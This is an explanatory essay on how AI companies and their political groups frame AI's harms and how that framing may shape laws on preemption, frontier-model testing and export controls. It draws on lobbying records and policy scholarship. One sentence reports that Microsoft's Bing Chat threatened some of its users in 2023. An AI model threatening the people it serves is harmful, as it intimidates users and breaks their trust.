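# How the AI industry frames AI's harms, and how framing affects what legislators regulate

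## Framing, lobbying and the laws in dispute

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) spend large sums describing it to voters and to the officials who might regulate it. They sometimes say that AI could kill a great many people unless governments act. At other times they say that clumsy rules would stifle the growth AI can bring, or that China will win the AI race if American companies slow down. Each description emphasizes some harms over others, and most include advice about what the law should do. Researchers, campaigners and the companies themselves disagree about how much these efforts change the law.

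### What a frame is

Scholars call a description of this kind a frame. Many start from Entman's (1993) definition in *Framing*, that to frame is to "select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more salient", meaning more noticeable or memorable, to promote a particular reading of the issue. People use frames to do up to four things. The example sentences here are invented, but anyone who follows American AI policy will have heard similar ones.

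- Define a problem: "Fifty states are writing fifty rulebooks for the same software."
- Diagnose its cause: "State legislators are rushing to regulate a technology that ignores their borders."
- Pass a moral judgment: "It is reckless to bury American start-ups in paperwork while China catches up."
- Propose a remedy: "Congress should set one national standard."

These sentences make up the patchwork argument, the claim that one national rule should replace differing state laws because they burden AI companies too much.

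Anthropic (2026), which develops the Claude models, described the same four elements quite differently when it announced a gift to a group that campaigns for AI safeguards. It identified the problem as models that could, in the wrong hands, threaten hospitals and the energy grid, and the cause as capabilities growing faster than governments' ability to handle them. It judged that protection has to come before the benefits. As a remedy, it proposed compulsory testing, independent evaluation, civil penalties and ultimately a way for governments to slow or block a dangerous model.

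Entman thought that what people leave out of a frame can matter as much as what they include. Anthropic's announcement, for example, does not mention discrimination, privacy or harm to children. Neither does the launch statement of Leading the Future, the best-funded political group on the other side, as preserved in Georgia CEO's *AI Industry Launches "Leading the Future" to Drive U.S. AI Leadership* (2025). Someone who read only these two documents would see a fierce disagreement but would not learn that hiring software can discriminate.

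Either frame could still be accurate, even if a company chose it because it was useful. Whether a claim is true, why a company makes it and how it affects the law are separate questions.

A framing effect, in the strict sense, is a change in opinion or behavior that comes from the description alone, while the facts stay the same. Entman illustrated this with an experiment in which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two programs against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. One program would save 200 people for certain, and the other had a one-third chance of saving everybody and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Given this description, 72 percent chose the certain option. When the experimenters instead said that 400 people would die under that option, 22 percent chose it.

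Political opponents usually cite different facts rather than describe the same facts in different words. Anthropic and Leading the Future do this, so a listener who changes her mind may have learned something new rather than responded to the framing. Entman warned that finding a frame in a text does not guarantee that it influenced anyone, because audiences have their own beliefs.

### Who the industry is

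"The industry" includes several kinds of organization. Frontier developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build frontier models, the most capable of their time. Large platforms such as Meta, Microsoft and Amazon put AI into products that people already use. Nvidia designs the chips. Venture investors, notably Andreessen Horowitz, own stakes in AI start-ups. Trade associations such as TechNet and NetChoice speak for many members at once, so no single company has to sign an unpopular position. The industry also includes political groups that companies, founders and investors fund. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) use "Big AI" for the developers, platforms and Nvidia together. The label suits their purposes as critics of these companies, but it hides a split within the group.

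Leading the Future has received $125 million from OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, his wife Anna, Andreessen Horowitz and that firm's founders, according to *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026). *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) summarizes the group's position as support for light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. Its main opponent, Public First Action, has received $40 million from Anthropic. Former members of Congress Chris Stewart, a Republican, and Brad Carson, a Democrat, founded Public First Action in November 2025, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC*.

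The two camps are closer on a national AI rule than their slogans suggest. Axios' *Anthropic pours $20 million into AI policy fight* (2026) lists among Public First Action's priorities opposition to overriding state rules "without a strong federal standard". That position leaves room for a national rule if it is strong enough.

Both camps also invoke China. Leading the Future promised to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority", by which it meant mainly rules that slow American developers. Anthropic wants tighter export controls on advanced chips, which would reduce chipmakers' sales. Because companies use the same concern to argue for both deregulation and new restrictions, claims about what "the industry" wants are usually too broad unless they name a company.

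### How companies reach officials

AI companies make some of their arguments directly to government. When an agency asks for views on a proposed rule or plan, companies submit public comments, which anyone can usually read later. They also pay lobbyists to meet officials in private. American lobbyists must report their clients, issues and spending, but not what they said. Company executives testify before legislative committees, often by invitation.

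The industry also tries to influence the public. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) reports the launch of Build American AI, an offshoot of Leading the Future that runs issue advertisements, chiefly arguing for federal rather than state regulation. Companies also pay for research. Birhane and colleagues list sponsored doctorates, joint grants and posts that let academics draw a company salary while publishing under a university's name. Such funding affects which questions researchers have the money to study, though it does not prove that a finding is slanted. Journalists also spread frames. One analysis that Birhane and colleagues cite found that 67 percent of the *New York Times*' quotations on AI came from representatives of technology companies and 6 percent from civil society.

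Elections are the most expensive channel. An ordinary political action committee, or PAC, collects limited contributions and gives money to candidates. Anthropic set one up in April 2026, and its employees may each give it up to $5,000 a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026). The Federal Election Commission, or FEC, lets a super PAC take unlimited contributions from individuals, corporations, unions and other PACs. A super PAC may also spend without limit for or against candidates, as long as it does not coordinate with any candidate or party, according to the Congressional Research Service's *PACs and Super PACs in Federal Election Campaigns*.

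Leading the Future is a super PAC and finances two others, one aimed at each party's voters. Public First Action is a 501(c)(4), a type of nonprofit that need not disclose its donors, and it funds three super PACs. Anthropic states that nobody may use its $40 million in gifts to the group to influence a candidate's election. The restriction does not apply to other donors' money, which the group can more easily spend on elections once Anthropic has paid for the policy work.

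AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 congressional races in the 2026 elections, according to a count that Stan reports. Much of the advertising never mentioned AI. Koltai found that Leading the Future's money paid for one advertisement praising a Texas Republican as a "MAGA warrior", after Donald Trump's slogan, and another praising a Utah Democrat for fighting MAGA. Such advertisements cannot frame AI, so if they affect AI law, they do so by changing who sits in Congress or by making legislators fear the super PACs.

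### State law, federal law and preemption

Most of the American disputes are about whether the states or the federal government may write the rules. A state legislature can regulate companies that do business in its state, and Congress can regulate for the whole country. When state and federal law conflict, the Constitution's Supremacy Clause gives federal law priority, which lawyers call preemption.

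Federal law can override state law in two ways, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2023), a primer for members of Congress. Congress can say so in a statute, which is express preemption, or courts can infer that Congress intended it, which is implied preemption. Courts infer this when a company cannot obey both laws, when the state law obstructs the federal law's purpose, or when federal rules are so thorough that they leave no room for state rules, as with nuclear safety.

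Supporters of preemption usually point to uniform rules and the expertise of federal agencies. Opponents answer that states can experiment, that state legislators are closer to voters and that state courts compensate people whom federal regulators failed to protect. These arguments are older than the AI industry. The primer quotes a 2010 article in which a defender of preemption warned that national businesses would otherwise face "complicated, overlapping, and sometimes even conflicting legal regimes". A legislator who complains of a patchwork in 2026 may not have gotten the idea from an AI company.

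Preemption can also be partial. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, that would for three years displace state rules aimed specifically at the development of AI models. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), an advocacy group, notes that the draft leaves in place state laws of general application and those on how people deploy and use AI. Under such a law, a state could still punish an employer for using a model to discriminate, but it could not tell a developer how to build one.

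On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. IA Magazine's *Trump Takes Aim at State Regulation of AI*, written for insurance agents, explains that the order, unlike a statute, neither invalidates state laws nor makes them easier to challenge in court. Congress had already refused twice that year to pass a statute preempting state AI laws. Axios' *Trump signs executive order targeting state AI laws* (2025) reports that senators voted 99 to 1 to strip a preemption provision from the budget bill, and that the annual defense bill went ahead without one despite heavy pressure from the White House and the technology industry.

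In 2025, 38 states adopted AI laws while Congress passed no significant ones, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray's *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push to Override State AI Regulation* (2026).

### Ten years of messages and laws

AI companies have changed what they emphasize over the decade, and the shift sometimes shows in one executive's public statements. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate panel that the government should license the most powerful models. In July 2024 he argued in the *Washington Post* that the urgent question was whether democracies or authoritarian states would control AI. The two positions are compatible, but they are arguments for different bills.

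The table pairs the most prominent message of each period with the main law in dispute. The periods overlap, and the companies never all said the same thing.

| Period | Prominent industry message | Main law in dispute |
|---|---|---|
| 2016–2022 | Voluntary ethics: large technology companies found the Partnership on AI (September 2016); Google publishes AI principles (June 2018) | The European Union's AI Act, which the European Commission proposes in April 2021 |
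| 2023 | Warnings: Altman asks for licensing (May 16); the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic sign a statement on the risk of extinction (May 30) | The AI Act, on which EU negotiators reach a deal in December |
| 2024 | Innovation and rivalry with China: Altman's article (July) | California's SB 1047, on the most advanced models, which the governor vetoes on September 29 |
| 2025 | Innovation, China and the patchwork: Leading the Future launches (August) | Federal preemption: the Senate rejects it (July 1); Trump signs his order (December 11) |
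| January–June 2026 | Reassurance: Meta's advertisements present data centers as a boon to farm towns | Federal preemption: the Obernolte–Trahan draft (June 4) |
| July–December 2026 | Talk of limits: Anthropic asks for a government power to slow or block dangerous models (July 21) | Federal rules for frontier models: the FRONTIER Act (July 23) and a Senate draft (September) |

Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the Senate draft in the last row would impose a duty of care on AI companies, override state AI laws and let the federal government block unsafe models. Anthropic had asked for a blocking power two months earlier, and Leading the Future had been asking for the override since its founding.

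### When a law matches a frame

Overlaps between industry frames and policy are easy to find. Trump justified his order by citing the risk that a patchwork of state laws would hold the country back, and the technology industry had lobbied for such a step, according to The Spokesman-Review. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, promise to avoid a patchwork, protect Americans from catastrophic risk and keep the United States the global leader in AI. These overlaps leave open whether an industry frame caused a law's content.

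The industry's framing may have changed legislators' minds. But legislators may also have wanted the donors' money and borrowed the donors' vocabulary afterwards to explain votes they would have cast anyway. Legislators may also shape the framing, because lobbyists study them and choose phrases they already like. Sometimes companies and legislators are reacting to the same events. In 2026, for example, Anthropic reported that one of its models had found serious vulnerabilities in every major operating system, which would worry a senator however anyone described it.

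Counting frames does not distinguish between these possibilities. Birhane and colleagues coded 100 news articles for mechanisms of regulatory capture, the steering of rules toward the regulated industry's interests and away from the public's, and found 249 instances. The most common arguments against regulation were that it stifles innovation, is red tape and goes against the national interest. This is good evidence of what people say, but the researchers state that they did not try to measure how much capture occurs or what causes it. Entman called the frame in a news story "the imprint of power", a record of who competed to dominate the text. A frame in a statute may similarly show who won without explaining how.

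Showing that a frame caused a law requires showing that the law would have been different if the companies had described AI differently. Failed attempts to change the law are as useful for testing this as successful ones. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against overriding state AI laws, but that December the president signed an order aimed at overriding them. The argument for doing so had hardly changed in those five months, so it cannot explain both results by itself, and something else must have differed, even if it was only who was deciding.

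## How the definition of a problem can shape a law

The people who draft a law have to decide whom it covers, what it requires of them and who will check that they comply. A frame can affect the law by changing one of these decisions or by changing whether the bill passes.

### From a harm to a bill

A frame identifies a harm, which suggests an object to regulate, such as an AI model, a use of the model, a product or a building. Choosing the object limits drafters' other choices. They need a threshold for what the law covers, measured in a unit that suits the object, such as computing power for a model or megawatts for a building. They need a duty that whoever controls the object can carry out, and an enforcer with authority over that person or company. The object also influences which committee gets the bill, and therefore which members can amend it and which lobbyists already know those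 members.

Five people could give five accurate descriptions of a general-purpose chatbot that answers questions, writes text, and runs on a large model in several data centers. Each description would lead to a different bill.

Suppose the chatbot could help just one person kill thousands. A rule that punishes users would come too late, so the drafters regulate the model before its release. They cannot list every dangerous ability in advance, so they cover models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power.

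If legislators are worried about a chatbot screening job applicants, the size of the model hardly matters, because a small model can discriminate as consistently as a large one. The harm happens when an employer makes a decision about a person. The bill therefore regulates the use of software in hiring, and it applies once the employer gives the software's output enough weight in the decision.

A parent may be worried about a chatbot that talks to her son at midnight, not about weapons or hiring. She would ask how the product checks his age and whether its design encourages him to stay. A bill written to address those concerns would cover chatbots that companies offer to minors, but not a hiring tool built on the same model.

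People who live near a data center may describe a chatbot as a load on the power grid. A bill based on that description would cover data centers regardless of what their computers calculate, because one that draws 300 megawatts to forecast the weather needs the same power lines as one that draws 300 megawatts to run a chatbot.

The chatbot can also be framed as an asset to protect in a race with China, where the harm is that America might fall behind. Drafters who agree with Leading the Future will remove rules that slow the chatbot's developer, and those who agree with Anthropic will restrict the chips that Chinese rivals buy. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief behind the first approach, that dismantling safety oversight will bring security through AI dominance. Abiri accepts that AI raises national security problems but thinks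 they call for stronger rules.

The table sets out an invented federal bill for each description.

| The chatbot as | Who must act | Main duty | Enforcer | Likely Senate committee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An aid to mass killing | Developers of models above a computing threshold | Test for dangerous abilities before release | Commerce Department or a new agency | Commerce |
| A screener of job applicants | Employers that rely on AI in hiring | Check for discrimination and hear appeals | Equal Employment Opportunity Commission | Health, Education, Labor and Pensions |
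| A product used by children | Companies that offer chatbots to minors | Check ages and remove harmful features | Federal Trade Commission | Commerce or Judiciary |
| A load on the power grid | Owners of data centers above a set number of megawatts | Pay for the power lines they need | Utility regulators | Energy and Natural Resources |
| An asset in a race with China | State governments, or chip exporters | Stop enforcing state AI rules, or obtain export licenses | Courts, or the Commerce Department | Commerce, or Banking |

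A company can see from such a table which description of the problem would burden it least. The developer of the model has little to do under the hiring bill, and the bill on mass killing does not cover a start-up that sells hiring software, because the start-up has never trained a large model. Each company therefore has a motive to prefer the description that burdens it less, though this does not show that either acts on that motive.

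What a law regulates also affects whether it works. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) presents a mathematical model of a regulator, a company that creates general-purpose AI and a specialist firm that adapts it. In the model, a weak safety standard can reduce safety if it applies only to the specialist, whereas suitable standards for both companies can improve both safety and performance. This result is theoretical and uses no data on real companies, but a hiring bill that left out developers could have the same weakness.

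Even after drafters have chosen what to regulate, a single definition can determine how much a legal duty requires. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the riskiest general-purpose AI models (models that can perform many tasks and go into many products) to report "serious incidents" to regulators. As LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* points out, how much providers must report depends on what counts as a serious incident. An official who has mass deaths in mind will expect far fewer reports than one who has discrimination in mind.

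One can also argue that the chatbot doesn't need its own bill. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025) describes a disagreement between people who see generative AI as a new class of technology that needs new laws and perhaps a new agency, and people who warn against starting over. The law professor Gregory Dickinson is in the second group. His *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that fraud committed with AI is still fraud, and that courts can usually apply the general law of contracts, injuries and crimes. By his reasoning, most of the invented bills should not advance past committee.

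Influence can also run the other way, from a legislator's committee to how she frames AI's harms. A senator on the energy committee, for example, has a reason to talk about electricity, since that is the part of AI her committee can do something about.

### Choosing the conflict

Political scientists studied fights over definitions long before AI. Schattschneider (1957), in *Intensity, Visibility, Direction and Scope*, called the definition of alternatives "the supreme instrument of power". He reasoned that each issue divides people differently, so whoever chooses the issue also determines who is on each side. In a debate about hiring software, applicants oppose employers. In a debate about electricity bills, households and some of those employers oppose the owners of data centers. In a debate about rivalry with China, American developers and voters are on the same side, against a foreign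 opponent. Schattschneider suggested that nationalism was the most divisive force of his day and noted that it also unifies people.

Schattschneider also thought that intense conflicts push out weaker ones. Critics who say that warnings of catastrophe distract from harms AI already causes, or is accused of causing, are making a version of this argument. Schattschneider did not test this idea, and he told his audience that a point of view like his "is not something that can be proved".

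Redefining a problem clearly seems to have worked in some cases. *Washington: The Real No-Spin Zone* (Berry, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2007) retells one from the political scientist William Riker. Senator Warren Magnuson of Washington State wanted to stop the Nixon administration from shipping nerve gas from Okinawa to the United States. The Pentagon had dropped its plan to use Seattle, and most senators were glad the gas was not coming to their states, so Magnuson could not win a vote about safety. He argued instead that the president had ignored a resolution requiring him to consult the Senate. This made the vote about the Senate's powers, and Magnuson won.

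Such maneuvers take place within one institution, but *The Politics of Disequilibrium* (Baumgartner and Jones, 1991), the proposal for a well-known book on agenda-setting, describes slower and larger changes. Agenda-setting is the process that determines which problems officials pay attention to. In Baumgartner and Jones's theory, a policy has an image, which is how people understand and discuss it, and a venue, which is the institution that controls it. While the image is good or dull, a few specialists can run the policy with little interference. When the image becomes negative, outsiders take an interest, and other committees, courts or state governments start making decisions too.

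A technology's public image can change because people learn more about its results, and nuclear power may be an example. In 1955 Americans expected it to produce electricity "too cheap to meter", but two decades later they thought it dangerous. The accident at Three Mile Island happened in 1979, too late to have caused that change. But by the mid-1970s governments and companies had spent billions of dollars on nuclear power, and the public had learned something about whether the promises were being met.

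In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), the political scientist Pepper Culpepper compared the rules on corporate takeovers in France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands. He found that managers usually got the rules they wanted when voters paid little attention, partly because politicians and journalists deferred to managers' expertise. Once voters care about an issue, a politician has more to gain by defying business. By this reasoning, an AI company that wanted quiet influence would describe AI as a technical matter for experts. Publicly warning that AI could kill everyone would be an odd choice for such a company, unless it expected the attention to produce a law it could accept.

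The economist George Stigler gave framing less weight. In a 1971 article he argued that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. A rule that earns each of five companies $100 million may cost each voter a dollar, so only the companies organize. Under this theory, what people say about the public interest need not matter much. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, note that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, though scholars now identify the article with the idea. A reassessment in ProMarket fifty years later concludes that he overclaimed. His theory still offers an alternative to framing as an explanation for any law that suits an industry, including a licensing law that protects incumbents and follows warnings of catastrophe.

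Dickinson applies Stigler's theory to technology companies such as Google and Facebook, which he expects to shape any rules meant to constrain them. This is one reason he prefers old law to new statutes. Many AI companies would welcome his conclusion, although it rests partly on distrust of technology companies.

Opponents frame issues too. In *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007), the political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman gave people competing arguments about limits on urban growth and about a hate group's plan to hold a rally. Strong arguments, which other participants had found persuasive, influenced people more than weak ones did, even when people saw the weak ones more often. Strong arguments on opposite sides tended to cancel each other out. Experiments that present only one frame may therefore exaggerate that frame's effect in a campaign.

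### How rarely lobbyists change the subject

A memorable story like Magnuson's nerve gas is a poor guide to how often framing has an effect. Berry and colleagues quote Druckman's warning that scholars who look for a framing effect nearly always find one. To avoid this, they drew a random sample of Washington lobbying organizations and asked each about the issue it had worked on most recently, which gave them 98 issues. They interviewed 315 lobbyists and officials about the arguments in use, then went back 18 to 24 months later to see what had changed.

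Only four of the 98 issues had acquired an important new frame. On three of them (logging roads, bankruptcy and taxes on internet sales), the new argument joined the old ones without replacing them. Only the fourth, a tax on telephone bills, was completely reframed. Phone companies had been pressing Congress to abolish the tax, but as the economy weakened, legislators began to talk about the $5 billion a year that the government would lose. No lobbyist caused this change, which defeated the effort to abolish the tax.

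The researchers offer several explanations. Opponents notice a new frame and attack it. Organizations have already hired staff and paid for research to support their old arguments. Lobbyists work in coalitions, and a new message may upset an ally. The same project produced the book *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), whose findings are still the strongest reason to doubt that a company can redefine an issue whenever it likes.

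But Berry and colleagues studied only reframing, and they stress that they could not observe how an issue was first framed. Most of their issues were already well advanced. Two years would also have been too short to detect the change in nuclear power's image. Chatbots reached a mass public only in late 2022, so companies and their critics had a chance to supply the first frames, which the study did not examine. Its result applies better to the patchwork argument, which is older than the AI industry.

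### Asking for more evidence

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that industries use calls for more research to delay regulation. Such calls are difficult to criticize because more research is usually a good idea. The paper prints three statements that are hard to tell apart with the subject removed, and asks the reader to guess which is about AI. One is a cancer doctor's 1965 statement to Congress about tobacco, and another comes from a 1990 paper against action on climate change. The one about AI is from a 2024 letter in which Representative Zoe Lofgren and colleagues opposed California's SB 1047.

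The resemblance does not show that the three had the same motive or were equally wrong. By 1965 the US Surgeon General had concluded that smoking causes lung cancer, but nobody had comparable evidence in 2024 that AI models cause mass casualties. The tobacco comparison is also a frame, and Casper and colleagues make it forcefully. They end with a former tobacco research chief's remark that a demand for scientific proof is "usually the first reaction of the guilty", though innocent people ask for proof too.

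Their account of why evidence may be missing is more persuasive. Companies hold much of the evidence. Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users in February 2023, and Microsoft fixed the problems without publishing a report on what had gone wrong. Some risks also leave little trace before they cause harm. The space shuttle *Challenger* flew nine successful missions before it was destroyed on its tenth. People with a stake in the industry also join the debate about how much evidence is enough. Of the seventeen academics who signed a prominent article calling for evidence-based AI policy, five, including a vice president of AI research at Meta, had company ties that the article did not disclose. A note was later added to the article saying that several authors had unlisted affiliations.

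Not everyone who asks for evidence speaks for industry. Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, wants lawmakers to wait until they understand AI's marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds to that of existing computer systems. The Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also reject policy based on speculative estimates of AI risk. Casper and colleagues themselves warn against treating these people as one bloc. People also make the argument about discrimination, not just about catastrophic risk, the risk that AI causes mass deaths, very large damage or human extinction. Jacob Helberg, then a senior adviser at a Stanford center, said that there had not been "massive evidence" of discrimination by AI.

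Casper and colleagues' best argument, which requires no judgment about motives, rests on a distinction between substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with AI, and process rules, which govern how they do it. A ban on releasing certain models is a substantive rule, while duties to register a model, assess its risks or report accidents are process rules. Lack of evidence about AI's dangers can be a reason to postpone a ban, but it is a reason to adopt reporting rules now, because they produce that evidence.

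This suggests checking a company's sincerity by seeing whether it supports rules that would supply the evidence it asks for. The check is imperfect. Casper and colleagues call the downside of registration "practically negligible", but they do not measure it. They concede that reports can lead to lawsuits and stricter laws, but answer that this would happen only if the evidence persuaded somebody. Even a company that sincerely thinks its models are safe could fear giving documents to people who want to sue it.

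### Safety techniques as arguments against oversight

*Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) examines how techniques that companies describe as protecting the public can also help companies with legal problems. Following the legal scholar Tim Wu, the paper distinguishes between avoiding a law and changing one.

Their clearest example of avoidance is a 2018 deal between Google and Mastercard. The companies wanted to know whether people who saw an online advertisement later bought the product in a shop, so they matched their records using encryption that hid each company's raw data from the other. Google said that neither side could see personally identifiable information about the other's users. Many privacy laws apply only to such information, so a technique that gives customers some protection can also support a claim that the law does not cover the deal.

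Yew and Judge use evaluations, the tests that developers run to find out what a model can do, to show how companies try to change laws. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have voluntary policies under which they take precautions if a model reaches a dangerous level of ability. In its policy, Anthropic describes evaluations as providing "strong evidence" about a model's skill. But in 2024 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote of SB 1047 that the "nascency" of the science was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". Yew and Judge see a loop in which companies present the tests as rigorous enough for self-regulation but too immature for binding law, and then pay for research to improve them.

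The two statements do not contradict each other. A company can rewrite its own policy in weeks if it discovers a bad test, but a bad test written into law may stay in force for years. Amodei's premise also has academic support. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025), from the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, argues that a model's score on safety tests does not indicate how it will behave after release, so regulators who rely on such scores cannot prevent harm. An argument that serves a company's interests can still be sound, though those interests are a reason to check it. Even if Amodei is right that the tests are poor, voluntary promises that depend on them are poor too, and a flexible law might be better than no law.

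Yew and Judge also discuss a 2021 submission in which Google urged the EU to leave open-source software outside the AI Act, arguing that it was critical to innovation. The final Act exempts open-source AI systems, except those in high-risk uses or subject to its bans and transparency rules. Google also asked the EU to give priority to privacy techniques that would have made some of the Act's data requirements hard to meet. The final Act has no explicit exemption for those techniques. Google's skill at framing cannot by itself explain why the first request was much more successful. Open-source software also has supporters in universities and among volunteer programmers, which may have helped.

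Yew and Judge's thesis is hard to refute because they do not claim that the techniques fail to protect people, and they do not need to prove bad intentions. This also makes the thesis less useful. Almost any safety measure that a company mentions to a regulator could count as "anti-regulatory", so calling a measure that does not show that a law would otherwise have been stricter.

### Four tests of influence

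Anyone who claims that a frame changed a particular law should be able to answer four questions. These questions suit process tracing, a method in which a researcher follows a decision step by step, looking for evidence of what caused it.

- Did the frame come before the change? If a senator proposed an exemption in March and a company first argued for it in May, the company's argument did not prompt the proposal. The right order proves little, however, because companies lobby all year and some statement of theirs will precede almost any amendment.
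- Did its wording or logic enter the legal text? Shared phrases are weak evidence, because either side may have borrowed them. It is more telling if the object, threshold and duty in the bill are the ones that the frame implies, especially if an earlier draft had different ones.
- Was a rival frame available? A frame that nobody contested may have won by default. If legislators heard a strong alternative and still changed the bill, there is more to explain.
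- Could money, party, public opinion or a focusing event explain the result as well? A focusing event is a sudden incident that draws attention to a problem, whatever anyone says about it.

It is hard to separate the effect of a frame from the effect of events. In 1991 the House of Representatives backed a giant particle accelerator, and a year later nearly the same members voted against it. Berry and colleagues cite the political scientist Bryan Jones, who explained that the members' preferences had not changed, but worry about the budget deficit had grown and opponents' talk of cost had become more effective. In a case like that, the frame and the event together change the vote, and a researcher who looked only at the speeches would overestimate the frame's effect.

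Money does not reliably determine who wins a policy fight. Leech and Pfaff, summarizing the 98-issue study, write that the groups with the most money were usually not the most likely to win. The study predates super PACs, which appeared in 2010, so it cannot rule out that a legislator who votes for a company's position in 2026 is thinking about the next election.

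## What companies tell governments: filings, lobbying records and interviews

In February 2025 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy invited the public to suggest what should go into a national AI Action Plan. It received 8,755 comments by the March 15 deadline, according to the law firm Mintz (2025). Most of the large AI companies sent one, and their comments are unusually easy to compare because they answered the same request within days of each other.

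### Four requests to the White House

Anthropic (2025) filed its comment on March 6. OpenAI (2025) followed on March 13, the same day as Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology* (2025). Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) summarized its comment on March 14 in *a16z’s Recommendations for the National AI Action Plan* (Ramaswamy, McCune and Perault, 2025).

| | Main harm named | Main remedies sought | Rivalry with other countries |
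|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | China overtakes the United States while state laws and copyright limits slow American developers | Voluntary partnership with the federal government, relief from state laws, freedom to train on copyrighted works | China supports nearly every request |
| Google | Misguided regulation holds back innovation | Federal preemption of state rules on frontier models, copyright exceptions for training | "Balanced" export controls that leave room for American sales |
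| Anthropic | Biological and cyber attacks, theft of models, economic disruption | Government testing of models, tighter chip controls, more electricity | China must not get advanced chips or stolen models |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Onerous rules help large platforms beat start-ups | Federal leadership on regulation, rules against harms, freedom to train on copyrighted works | Start-ups help America keep its lead |

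OpenAI proposed that companies voluntarily keep the Commerce Department informed about what their models can do and what risks they pose. In return, the federal government would protect them from state laws on the security of frontier models. As an example, OpenAI cited California's SB 1047, a bill the governor had already vetoed. It also complained of a patchwork of 781 state AI bills, but that figure counts proposals, which have no legal force unless they pass.

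OpenAI brings up China even when it discusses copyright. The company wants American law to treat training on copyrighted works as fair use, so that developers do not need the owners' permission. If Chinese developers can use any data they like and American ones lose fair use, it wrote, "the race for AI is effectively over". But American developers could pay for licenses. They would have higher costs and perhaps less data, but that would not amount to losing the race.

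OpenAI mentioned some present harms, but mostly as faults of DeepSeek, a Chinese competitor. It warned that DeepSeek's models put users' privacy at risk and more readily explain how to commit identity fraud. It mentioned the cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks of frontier models only briefly, in parentheses. It did not mention discrimination, harm to children or the loss of jobs to AI.

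Anthropic used DeepSeek's R1 model to argue that the government should be able to test any powerful model, foreign or American. In Anthropic's tests, R1 answered most questions about making biological weapons, even when the questioner's malicious intent was obvious. Anthropic also reported that its own latest model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had made "concerning improvements" in its ability to help with parts of such work. OpenAI argued for removing rules because it saw R1 as evidence that America's lead was shrinking, a claim compatible with Anthropic's findings.

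In 2025, Anthropic wrote that developers should have to test their models if there was evidence of critical risks to national security, and that the government first needed the means to gather that evidence. By 2026 it was asking for compulsory testing outright. Its firmest requests in 2025 were about chips. It wanted to ban sales to China of the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market, and to lower the limit of 1,700 advanced chips that many other countries could then order without a license.

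Anthropic also discussed economic disruption, which OpenAI left out. It expected AI systems to match the abilities of Nobel Prize winners as early as late 2026, and it asked the Census Bureau to collect better data on how people use AI at work. It did not mention discrimination or harm to children, and it made no request about state laws or copyright. Neither company mentioned human extinction, although both chief executives had signed the statement about that risk less than two years earlier.

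Some of the requests would earn both companies money. Both asked for faster approval of power lines and data centers, and both wanted the government to buy more AI. Anthropic proposed that the administration find every task in which federal employees process text, images, audio or video, and add AI to it. OpenAI said security approvals for AI tools took 12 to 18 months and asked for faster ones. As suppliers, the two companies agree on more than their division into a safety camp and an innovation camp suggests.

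Google objected most directly to talk of risk. It wrote that policymakers had for too long paid "disproportionate attention to the risks", according to *Google calls for weakened copyright and export rules in AI policy proposal* (Wiggers, 2025). Congress had passed no significant statute on AI's risks, so the complaint doesn't fit federal law well, but it is more plausible for the European Union or some state legislatures. Google asked the government to preempt "a chaotic patchwork of state-level rules on frontier AI development", TechTarget reports. It also wanted to keep training models on publicly available copyrighted material, according to MLex's *Google seeks AI investment, adoption from US government* (2025).

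Andreessen Horowitz wanted some of the same things but cast start-ups as the victims. Tech Policy Press' *How Tech and Civil Society Are Nudging Trump on AI Policy* quotes the firm's warning that onerous rules would "make it harder for Little Tech to compete with larger platforms". The firm has a reason to speak for start-ups because it owns stakes in them, but its point may still be sound, since a fixed compliance cost takes a larger share of a small company's budget.

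A company can also send one message itself and another through an association. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, sent a comment focused on managing serious risks to national security and public safety. The trade association NetChoice, by contrast, recommended "permissionless innovation", under which companies may develop a new technology freely unless there is compelling evidence of serious harm. Google's own comment did not mention that it supports the Forum.

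### Language the White House had already used

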